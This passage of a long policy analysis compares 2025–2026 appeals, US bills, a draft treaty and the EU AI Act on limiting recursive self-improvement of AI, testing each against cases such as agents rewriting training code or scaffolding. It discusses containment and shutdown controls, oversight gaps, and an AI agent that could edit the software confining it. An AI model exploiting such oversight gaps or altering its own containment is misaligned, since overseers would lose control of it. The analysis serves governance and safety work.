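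- A slowdown lets the company reach any level, but later than it otherwise would. This is hard to check, because nobody knows how fast the company would have gone without the rule. A drafter could get round the problem by fixing a pace, for example one new model a year.
- A disclosure rule lets the company do as it likes, provided that it reports what it does. A missing or false report is the breach.

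Conditions on how long a limit lasts make these differences less clear. A cap that rises whenever developers prove that their safeguards are good enough works as a slowdown, but if nobody can say what proof would be enough, it works as a permanent ban on everything above the cap. A cap also depends on companies disclosing their work, since an inspector cannot measure what they hide.

### The appeals around the UN General Assembly

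*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which leaders signed on 21 September, asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and proposes exploring an international institution. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland does not mention self-improvement, and testing before deployment could miss models that a company keeps for its own research. The call does say that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control". An AI system that chose its own research aims would not be under human direction, but the call attaches no rule to this principle.

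Support grew quickly. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters on 22 September. Two days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety, reported support from more than 27 heads of state and government.

The three organisations gave that figure in their own statement, which welcomed the leaders' call and added a demand that governments "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". Their main reason was that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that AI improving itself would widen the gap. A government can accept this argument without believing that AI systems will develop their own goals, which may make it easier to use in diplomacy.

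The organisations propose a cap but do not suggest a level. They object that companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. Starting from the companies' limits is practical because they already exist, but companies can change them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If governments adopted that definition as the common threshold, they might have to enforce it almost immediately.

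The 2026 statement makes no exception for human approval, so a company above the threshold would be in breach even if its managers had approved every experiment. Below the threshold, nobody would have to authorise anything. By contrast, the example that two of the same organisations published with the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025 would allow a company to let its AI systems improve themselves to any extent, once a person had authorised it.

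On enforcement, AI Safety Connect and its partners ask for an independent authority. Developers would have to show it that their most capable systems meet safety requirements. This explicitly applies to "internal deployment", so it covers models that a company uses only in its own research, which the Venice scientists had left out. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings without the company's permission. Governments would also prepare an international response to crises, including ways to shut systems down. The statement asks for clear rules on liability but proposes no penalties.

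By 28 September, nine individuals and 22 organisations had signed the new statement, including the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum had hosted the Beijing dialogue. No leading AI company had signed. The Global Call had more than 200 individual signatories at its launch, so the new statement's specific demand may have put some people off, although the statement had been public for only four days.

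The Future of Life Institute also replied to the leaders directly. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, wanted countries to press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until researchers had learned how to make it safe. He mentioned no threshold, and "pressure" could mean anything from a diplomatic complaint to a law. His request is best read as a call to slow down immediately while governments work on something firmer. He wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement including China and the United States. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed inspectors the week before, and he warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability in return for accepting them.

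Both texts cite Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, but the civil society statement says he asked companies to limit self-improvement, while Brakel's says he urged countries to put pressure on companies. The difference matters to anyone citing Türk in support of regulation.

Neither text specifies who would decide that self-improvement had become safe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence included conditions for lifting the ban. The 2026 texts include none, so a company could declare its safety research finished and an opponent could keep asking for more studies.

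### Appeals from researchers

On 29 September, current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to curb their plans for self-improving systems. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected videos of them speaking for a project called frominside.ai. Skai.gr's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν τις εταιρείες που αναπτύσσουν αυτοβελτιούμενα συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of a Reuters story, reports that they think the companies are doing too little to protect the public from systems that could outgrow human control. One participant, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, said the risk was escalating very quickly.

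This is a plea to the companies and the public to slow down. Personal testimonies give a drafter less to use than an agreed text, but the researchers know how the companies work. They said that laboratories reward employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. If that is right, it weakens the case for letting companies enforce their own limits on self-improvement, because the employees who would have to call a halt have the least to gain from doing so. The researchers also insisted that their fears were sincere and not a marketing device.

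About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a different appeal in October. According to *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες* (Amprazis, 2026), they called for mandatory safety standards, independent audits, a record of serious incidents and an international body to oversee the most advanced AI. They also wanted air-gapping, which keeps a computer system physically disconnected from other networks.

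These measures would help enforce a limit on self-improvement, but they do not set one. An air-gapped model could not rent chips elsewhere or send out a copy of itself, but it could still design its successor on the isolated machines, which in a large company might be among the most powerful in the world. Hinton and Bengio had both signed the Beijing red line on self-improvement, and their support for an oversight body does not mean they have abandoned it. Such a body could settle questions the Beijing text left open, such as whose approval counts.

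### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The statement also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The Future of Life Institute's founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed it, and the institute published its own, more specific demands the same day.

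*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, CeSIA's director Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Irving also signed. Because the signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, the list cannot be read as support for restricting self-improvement. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that believes its own dominance serves the greater good.

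The signatories ask readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". They do not propose banning, capping or slowing self-improvement, or even requiring companies to report it. According to the introduction above the statement, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but the signatories condemn only Anthropic. If investors and employees had left Anthropic, its rivals could have continued the research.

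Aguirre dealt with this problem in his own comment by asking Anthropic to stop its drive for recursive self-improvement immediately and to support binding legislation that would make its competitors stop too. This is the clearest call for a prohibition among the autumn's appeals, with no exception for human approval and no end date. Aguirre wrote that most experts believe people would lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI systems that improved themselves autonomously. Most of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also feared automated AI research, but they disagreed about red lines.

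Critics base the charge of inconsistency on Anthropic's own words. The Future of Life Institute quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Tegmark contrasted this with the company's description of the same work to investors as a "competitive advantage". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise describes a disconnect between the company's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. The center also objects that in February Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

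Amodei's warning does not strictly contradict Anthropic's research, because a company may believe that self-improvement is dangerous and that rivals will pursue it anyway, and conclude that it should stay in front. In June, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown, which would remove that reason for racing. The signatories reject the idea that good intentions justify developing self-improving AI first. Their strongest evidence is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone, the only promise it could keep without its rivals' agreement. The company has lost friends over the dispute, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes it as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies who helped make it.

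On its page, the Future of Life Institute attributes to the statement a sentence about curbing Anthropic's political influence, but the published version does not contain that sentence.

### What the texts mean by recursive self-improvement

The people asking for limits on recursive self-improvement do not share a definition of the term, and most of the texts do not offer one. The closest thing to a definition is often a passing phrase, sometimes in press coverage.

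| Source | Wording | Does it cover building a successor? | Must the AI act autonomously? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Connect | "AI that improves itself" | Not stated | Not stated |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | "Recursively self-improving AI" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute | "AI that can build itself" | Probably | Not stated |
| Aguirre, on the same page | AI systems that "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors" | Yes | Yes |
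| Constantin | "AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems" | Yes | No |

Aguirre's wording is the most useful to a drafter. It covers successors, which the Global Call's example omitted, and doesn't cover an engineer who uses a coding assistant. But it would also exempt a company whose staff approve whatever their AI proposes, if a court accepts that such a system is not autonomous. Constantin's wording is too broad, because it already covers much of the work at every leading laboratory.

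The texts also differ on whether self-improvement has begun. Brakel's request to limit its use "immediately" makes sense only if companies are already doing it, while the civil society statement warns of "crossing this RSI threshold", which implies that it has not yet been crossed. The Future of Life Institute supported both texts within the same week. They are compatible if the threshold is a degree of automation that companies have not reached, but a government would then need to know that degree, and neither text specifies it.

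### What the companies accepted and offered

On 29 September, while campaigners were asking for limits, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia and describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this.

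None of the four layers in Mascellino's account limits the use of AI in AI research or mentions self-improvement. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The accord goes further than the heads of state did in one respect, by covering models during training as well as deployment. A board that took the accord seriously could ask how much of the next model an AI system had designed. But the company would disclose this to its own directors and auditor, and would have no duty to tell the public or to stop.

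Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and project optimism. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the president plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He also backed a rapid expansion of data centres. A shortage of computing power is one of the few things that might slow automated research, so the expansion could do more to speed up self-improvement than the accord does to restrain it.

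The signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to somewhat more. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to risks from "growing autonomy" and loss of control. They promised to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to comply with safety standards recognised by national authorities "across the model lifecycle". A national authority could use that phrase to regulate how developers build models as well as how they release them. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed initially. AI Safety Connect also signed, six weeks after asking for a limit on self-improvement, which suggests that it saw better evaluation as a step towards that limit.

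Three weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

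This would limit the result of self-improvement but not the process. A company could automate all of its research and dismiss its researchers, as long as its models stayed under the current limit. Inspection would be much easier, because an inspector could test the model without having to work out who or what had designed it. But a company with fully automated research could reach each limit quickly, and there would be constant pressure to approve the next one. The civil society groups' proposal would avoid this weakness if its threshold measured the research itself.

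The limit then depends on the measure used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers can calculate perplexity exactly and with little computation. But a model can become much better at research through practice on scored tasks or better scaffolding without predicting ordinary text any better.

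Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that capping it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Coding and running experiments can be trained this way, so a cap could encourage companies to train the skills an AI system needs to improve AI.

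## Bills and draft treaties that would write the prohibition into law

A court cannot apply a one-sentence red line without definitions, penalties and a person to hold responsible. In September 2026, members of the US Congress announced two bills that try to supply these. Ro Khanna's bill would ban self-improving AI by name, while Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's would ban superintelligence and any AI system able to automate AI research. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, had already drafted a treaty that restricts research into better AI methods, whether people or AI systems do it, and so avoids having to define self-improvement.

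### Khanna's ban on self-improving models

Khanna, a Democrat from California, gave CNBC a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act in late September. According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, the bill would ban AI models that recursively self-improve. It would also forbid models from changing their core objectives, or the controls that confine them and switch them off, without human involvement. Both bans would last until the government had safeguards in place and an agency had given its approval.

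Stan's account of the summary does not define recursive self-improvement, so the ban could cover anywhere from almost none to almost all of what the leading companies now do, depending on the full text.

The rule on shutdown and containment is easier to apply than the one on "core objectives." An engineer can list the files and permissions that make up a shutdown control and log every change to them. A trained model has no file that lists its objectives, so a regulator would have to infer a change from how the model behaved.

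The bill specifies whose approval counts, which the Beijing scientists left open. A federal agency would have to approve the activity, so a manager's signature would not be enough. But the agency does not exist yet, and the ban would also continue until the safeguards were in place. If Congress created the agency but gave it too little money to write rules, a temporary ban could last for many years. The agency might also give a company standing permission to automate its research, which would remove most of the ban's effect.

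The agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. It would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, who would report directly to the agency. Auditors could be especially helpful in overseeing self-improvement, because they could see who designed an experiment and ask whether the person who approved it had read it. A regulator cannot learn this from a register of training runs.

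Khanna's proposed criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A research director who let an AI system design its successor might escape these penalties if "deploy" meant releasing a model to customers. To cover that case, the full text would need to count internal use as deployment or create a separate offence of running an unapproved self-improvement project.

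Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including MIRI, Palisade Research and the evaluator METR, and not on what AI executives asked for. He had not yet introduced it when CNBC reported on it. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Khanna will probably need to introduce his in the next one. Democrats won both houses in November, which improves his chances, but President Trump could veto the bill.

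### How a ban on superintelligence reaches self-improvement

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than usual. The definition includes any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

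The bill's one-page summary does not mention self-improvement, but the bill covers it. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill and is undefined. The prohibition relies on another term, "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying (even internally) a system with any of them.

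Another precursor is a system's ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A model that rewrites its own memory or settings could fall under this precursor. A model that designs a separate successor falls under automated research, so the bill avoids the gap in the Global Call's example, which covers only systems that improve "themselves".

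Both ban a capability, so a company could break them without using its model for research. The bill's sponsors made this problem worse by stating in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". *Reason* concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories have already developed.

A defence lawyer could answer that "automate" means doing the whole process, which present models cannot do without people. That answer would not help with "greatly accelerate", which is a much easier condition to meet. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. A prosecutor could reasonably call a doubling "great". So the magazine's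 conclusion is probably right, though its argument about "automate" is weaker than the argument from "greatly accelerate".

The verbs in the prohibition extend it well beyond developers. "Possess" could apply to a university or a hobbyist with a downloaded copy of a capable open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights). "Fund" could apply to an investor. The ban on possession does fix a problem in the Global Call's wording, because a company could not train a forbidden model and then store its weights. To get that result without exposing hobbyists to liability, a drafter could give owners time to surrender or delete the weights.

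Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties would also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. A developer whose early tests suggested that a model would be good at AI research might therefore commit a crime by finishing the training run, even if it hoped for a different result.

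These penalties accompany a permanent ban on superintelligence, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before releasing a model. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removing a model's ability to resist being switched off may be practical, but removing its ability to speed up AI research would mean removing much of its programming skill.

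Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Casar told reporters that other critics, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy, but the domestic ban would not depend on them.

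The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress in September. Since the elections, Casar has focused on self-improvement itself. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. If he copies its list of precursors, the skinny bill will be just as broad and may cover the coding models that millions of people use. A narrower version would prohibit companies from letting AI run their research without people, but would not restrict the models' abilities.

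### Reporting before prohibition

Two other members of the House, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, introduced a bill to measure self-improvement first. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier AI companies. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves. The center's tests before a model's release would have to cover that ability directly.

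The bill would also let federal evaluators request a company's own figures on AI-driven development as part of testing agreements between government and industry. Evaluators could ask for estimates of how much work the company had completed without human review, and how it had arrived at those estimates. A ban based on autonomy would need this information, but a company that declined to sign an agreement might not have to disclose it. The bill sets no threshold at which research would have to stop.

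A June 2026 amendment by Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, takes the opposite approach, adding the phrase "recursively self-improving AI" to a law without a way to apply it. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would widen a statutory definition to include any AI process that "may possess" certain "indicator properties of ambition", among them recursive self-improvement, misalignment, hacking and deception. Self-improvement is poor evidence of ambition, because a company can order a system with no aims of its own to tune the next model. Since almost any advanced system "may" have the property, the definition would probably include more systems than Sherman intended.

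### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop countries from developing more capable AI until they could do so without catastrophic risk, while letting people keep using safe existing applications.

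The treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the shorter rounds of training that improve a finished model. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring. The training licence that ControlAI proposes for the United States begins at 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap on training runs.

Better algorithms would erode the cap, as they would the licences in *A Narrow Path*. Suppose developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of capability. After *t* years, a run at the cap would match a present-day run with 3^*t* times the compute. That would be equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in about two years and more than 10^26 FLOP in five. A country could keep to the cap and still develop the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent.

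The draft treaty's article on restricted research forbids work that improves the methods for building frontier models. It also forbids work that would make compliance harder to verify, such as developing ways to train a large model on scattered computers that inspectors cannot find. The prohibition applies whether a person or an AI system does the work.

Because of that last condition, the treaty does not need to define self-improvement. An inspector who finds a forbidden training method does not have to establish who invented it, how autonomous the inventor was, or whether the result is a new version of the same model or a separate successor. Designing a better training algorithm breaks the rule whether a model does it in a weekend or an engineer does it in a year. Human approval at each stage does not matter either, so a company cannot comply by having employees sign off on whatever its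 AI proposes.

A drawback is that the article also restricts human research. *A Narrow Path* would let people keep improving trained AI systems as long as they did not use other trained systems to do it. But under MIRI's draft, a doctoral student who discovered a more efficient way to train language models might have to stop, and a journal might be unable to publish the result. Governments have restricted research before, for example on nuclear weapons, but research on training methods involves far more people and needs much less equipment. In the United States, a ban on publication would also raise free speech questions.

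Under the article, the drafters also no longer have to define AI improving AI, but they do have to define what counts as improving a frontier method. Many of the relevant techniques come from general mathematics and computing. A statistician might find a faster optimisation method for weather forecasts that also works on language models, and a safety researcher who learned how a model reasons might see how to make it reason better. An article that covered both discoveries would stop useful work, but if it covered only research intended for frontier AI, scientists could continue forbidden work by describing it differently.

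Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled the details of the article. This is a serious gap because the treaty depends on the article, but it may be unavoidable, since a fixed list of forbidden topics would become outdated as methods changed. An international body could keep the list current, but rival governments could dispute each revision. Inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as data centres, which makes compliance with the article much harder to verify than compliance with the caps.

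Of the texts that address self-improvement, MIRI's is the hardest to evade by shifting work between humans and AI systems. It suits a government that has already decided to stop all growth in AI capability. A government that wants to stop only AI-led research and let human researchers continue would still need to define AI-led research, which MIRI avoided doing.

### Aguirre's way of counting compute

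Keep the Future Human, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes caps on compute, with a counting rule that treats work by people and work by AI differently. Aguirre would limit training to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and running a finished system to 10^20 FLOP per second.

A company normally counts only the arithmetic in its own training run. Aguirre would count every digital computation whose result could have changed the model's output, including those that prepared the data. If an AI system produced some of the data, the computing behind that system counts too, as does the computing behind any AI that helped make that system. The count stops where a person has "provided a significant change to the input".

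Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and has it design a second model of the same size without significant human input. The second model then counts as 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within the cap. If the second model designs a third, the total reaches 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and the third model is illegal, although its own training run was no larger than the others. The computing used for the design work would raise the total further. If people had substantially reworked the design before the third run, the count would start again and the company could go ahead.

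The rule therefore limits how many generations of AI can build on one another without human involvement, but does not mention self-improvement. Unlike any of the American bills, it also gives companies a reason to keep people involved, since human work lets them train larger models under the same cap.

Its weak point is the word "significant". If an engineer rewrites a tenth of the AI's code, the company will want to treat that as a significant change. Aguirre asks for conservative counting, which includes a computation unless there is a clear reason to believe it had no effect. This makes concealment harder, but a single AI-written software library could then link a new model to a long chain of older ones. Companies whose AI systems write most of their code would need detailed records of which parts people wrote, and many probably do not keep them.

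Aguirre also wants the chips to enforce the limits. Keep the Future Human describes chips that can determine their location and shut down if they are in the wrong place, that connect only to other chips on an approved list, and that perform only as much training as a regulator has licensed. The approved list would cap the size of a cluster. A meter could count the operations in a training run, but it could not detect whether a person had made a significant change to the data. A regulator would still need the company's records to enforce that part of the rule.

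### What the EU AI Act covers

These texts are still proposals. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out that no law specifically limits what frontier laboratories may do with the AI systems that result from recursive self-improvement. The newsletter's author opposes legal standards of this kind for now, because he doubts that policymakers could design them well and expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible or desirable. General AI laws may still apply to some of the work, and the most important test of whether they do is the EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024.

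The EU AI Act prohibits several uses of AI, such as social scoring, but not self-improvement. It places its heaviest duties for frontier models on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The act's preamble lists models "training other models" among the risks to consider. A company that sells such a model in Europe should therefore examine whether the model could help build others, but the act does not require the company to stop using it that way.

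The duties are much less certain for a model that a company never sells. They generally begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. This exclusion seems to cover an unreleased model that a company uses only to build its next model.

A regulator could argue the opposite. According to the preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system that the developer sells or puts into service. The preamble exempts purely internal processes only if they are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an internal model to design its commercial ones could hardly call that work inessential. But the preamble is not binding, and under the act a system built for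 a company's own use is put into service only if the company uses it in the EU. Most leading developers do their research in the United States.

The act covers more if the company later releases the model. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission treats a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, so a developer's duty to assess risks includes the months when it uses the model internally before release. The company could avoid this duty by never releasing its best model, and instead using it for research and selling only the models it helps build.

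Even the duty to report serious incidents has an uncertain scope. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and strengthening incentives for voluntary reports. Both incidents affected outsiders, who could raise the alarm themselves. When an AI system designs its successor inside a company, nobody outside is immediately harmed, so the company can easily conclude that it has no incident to report.

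## Which activities each definition forbids: the same cases under every text

A compliance officer at an AI company would probably ask whether a particular agent may make a particular change, rather than whether the company is pursuing recursive self-improvement. The answer differs greatly among the main texts. Of seven kinds of work that AI companies do or may soon do, only chip design is treated roughly the same under all of them.

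### Seven cases under five texts

In each case, a company uses its best model to help build the next one. A manager has agreed to the work in general terms, and no government agency has approved it. The five texts are Asilomar principle 22, IDAIS's Beijing statement, the ban in *A Narrow Path*, the example that accompanies the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and Khanna's bill as Stan summarises it.

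| Case | Asilomar, 2017 | Beijing, 2024 | *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Global Call example, 2025 | Khanna's bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer uses a coding assistant | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| An agent changes training code unattended | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden if the help is considerable | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| A model writes or grades training data for its successor | Probably allowed | Unclear | Forbidden if the help is considerable | Probably allowed | Unclear |
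| A program searches for better model designs | Probably allowed | Forbidden unless people assist | Depends on the search program | Allowed | Unclear |
| AI designs chips | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| An agent rewrites its own scaffolding | Allowed with strict controls | Forbidden unless people assist | Unclear | Allowed if authorised | Probably forbidden |
| AI runs a project from idea to trained model | Allowed with strict controls | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably forbidden |

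Principle 22 forbids nothing and at most requires controls. Khanna's ban is temporary, so "forbidden" in his column means forbidden until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the work. Strictly speaking, the rules from the Beijing scientists and the Global Call's organisers concern what a system is able to do, rather than the work it does. The table treats the work as evidence of the ability.

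In September 2026 the newsletter Turing Post distinguished between what an AI system improves and which decisions people let it make, which explains many of these differences. For example, a model may decide on its own how to speed up one piece of software while a person sets the research question. *A Narrow Path* mainly considers what the system improves, so human supervision does not exempt a project from its ban. The Beijing rule also considers who decides, and permits improvement that people approve and assist with.

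### Code

An engineer asks a coding assistant for a function, reads it and adds it to the training software. Principle 22 does not apply, because nobody designed the assistant to improve itself recursively. The Beijing rule requires human approval and assistance, and the engineer provides both. The engineer's decision to add the code also counts as authorisation under the Global Call's example. Khanna's summary does not define recursive self-improvement, but a model that answers a single request is not running a loop.

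It is unclear whether *A Narrow Path* forbids this, since Andrea Miotti called it an edge case and the plan has no exception for a person who reads every line. A later version of the rule, in ControlAI's 2025 submission to the White House on American AI policy (*Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*), adds that the purpose is "to prevent runaway AI development that humans cannot control". A court could use that purpose to excuse an engineer who understands each change.

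An agent that works on the training software all night and merges its changes before anyone has read them is harder to excuse. One trained system is improving another, and *A Narrow Path* forbids that if the help is considerable. It is less certain that the Beijing statement forbids it, because better training code is neither a new AI system nor a change to the agent. If it does count as improvement, the company is in breach because no human assisted. Under Principle 22, the answer depends on whether the company built the agent for this purpose or gave a general coding model access to the files.

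According to Turing Post, OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to speed up kernels, the low-level routines that run its models, and to improve a smaller model for speculative decoding, in which the small model drafts text quickly and the large one checks it. The work on the small model is a clear case of one found system improving another, so *A Narrow Path* would forbid it if the help was considerable. The Beijing scientists would not require approval for it, because the small model is presumably weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

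It is much harder to judge whether each definition forbids GPT-5.6 Sol's work on kernels. Faster kernels don't change a model's weights, so the work does not clearly improve an existing system. But if GPT-5.6 Sol itself runs on those kernels, it now works faster, and the Beijing statement does not specify whether that counts as improvement. Speed matters a great deal to a company whose agents do research, because it lets them run more experiments on the same chips.

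Khanna's separate rule on containment and shutdown controls could apply to the agent even if it improves nothing. An agent with permission to edit training software might also be able to edit the software that confines it, and doing so would break the rule. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the two sets of files separate.

### Training data and grading

Companies often have a model write training data, called synthetic data, for the next one. For example, the model produces ten solutions to a maths problem, a program discards those with the wrong answer, and the company trains the new model on the rest. A model can also grade the new model's answers during training, which reinforces whatever the grader scored highly.

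Both jobs give the older model influence over the new one, and grading probably gives it more. An engineer can read a sample of the synthetic solutions, but a grader's preferences are spread over millions of scores. Even reading the data may not reveal the older model's influence. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the same base model on the lists, it also showed a preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not generally carry over between different base models, but companies often train new versions from the same base.

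*A Narrow Path* forbids both jobs if the help is considerable. A small grader could meet that test, since its grades can determine how a much larger model behaves. The Beijing rule first requires comparing the abilities of the two models. Companies often use a large model's answers to train a smaller and cheaper one, and the rule does not cover this if the result is clearly weaker. If the result is a stronger successor, the rule's application depends on whether supplying the data counts as helping in "creating" it. A drafter could ask whether the company would have got a similar model without that data.

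The Global Call's example probably allows the work because the successor is a different system. If the model instead grades its own further training, it is improving itself, and the company needs authorisation once the improvement is significant. The company might use the same grader, data and software in both cases.

### Searching for designs

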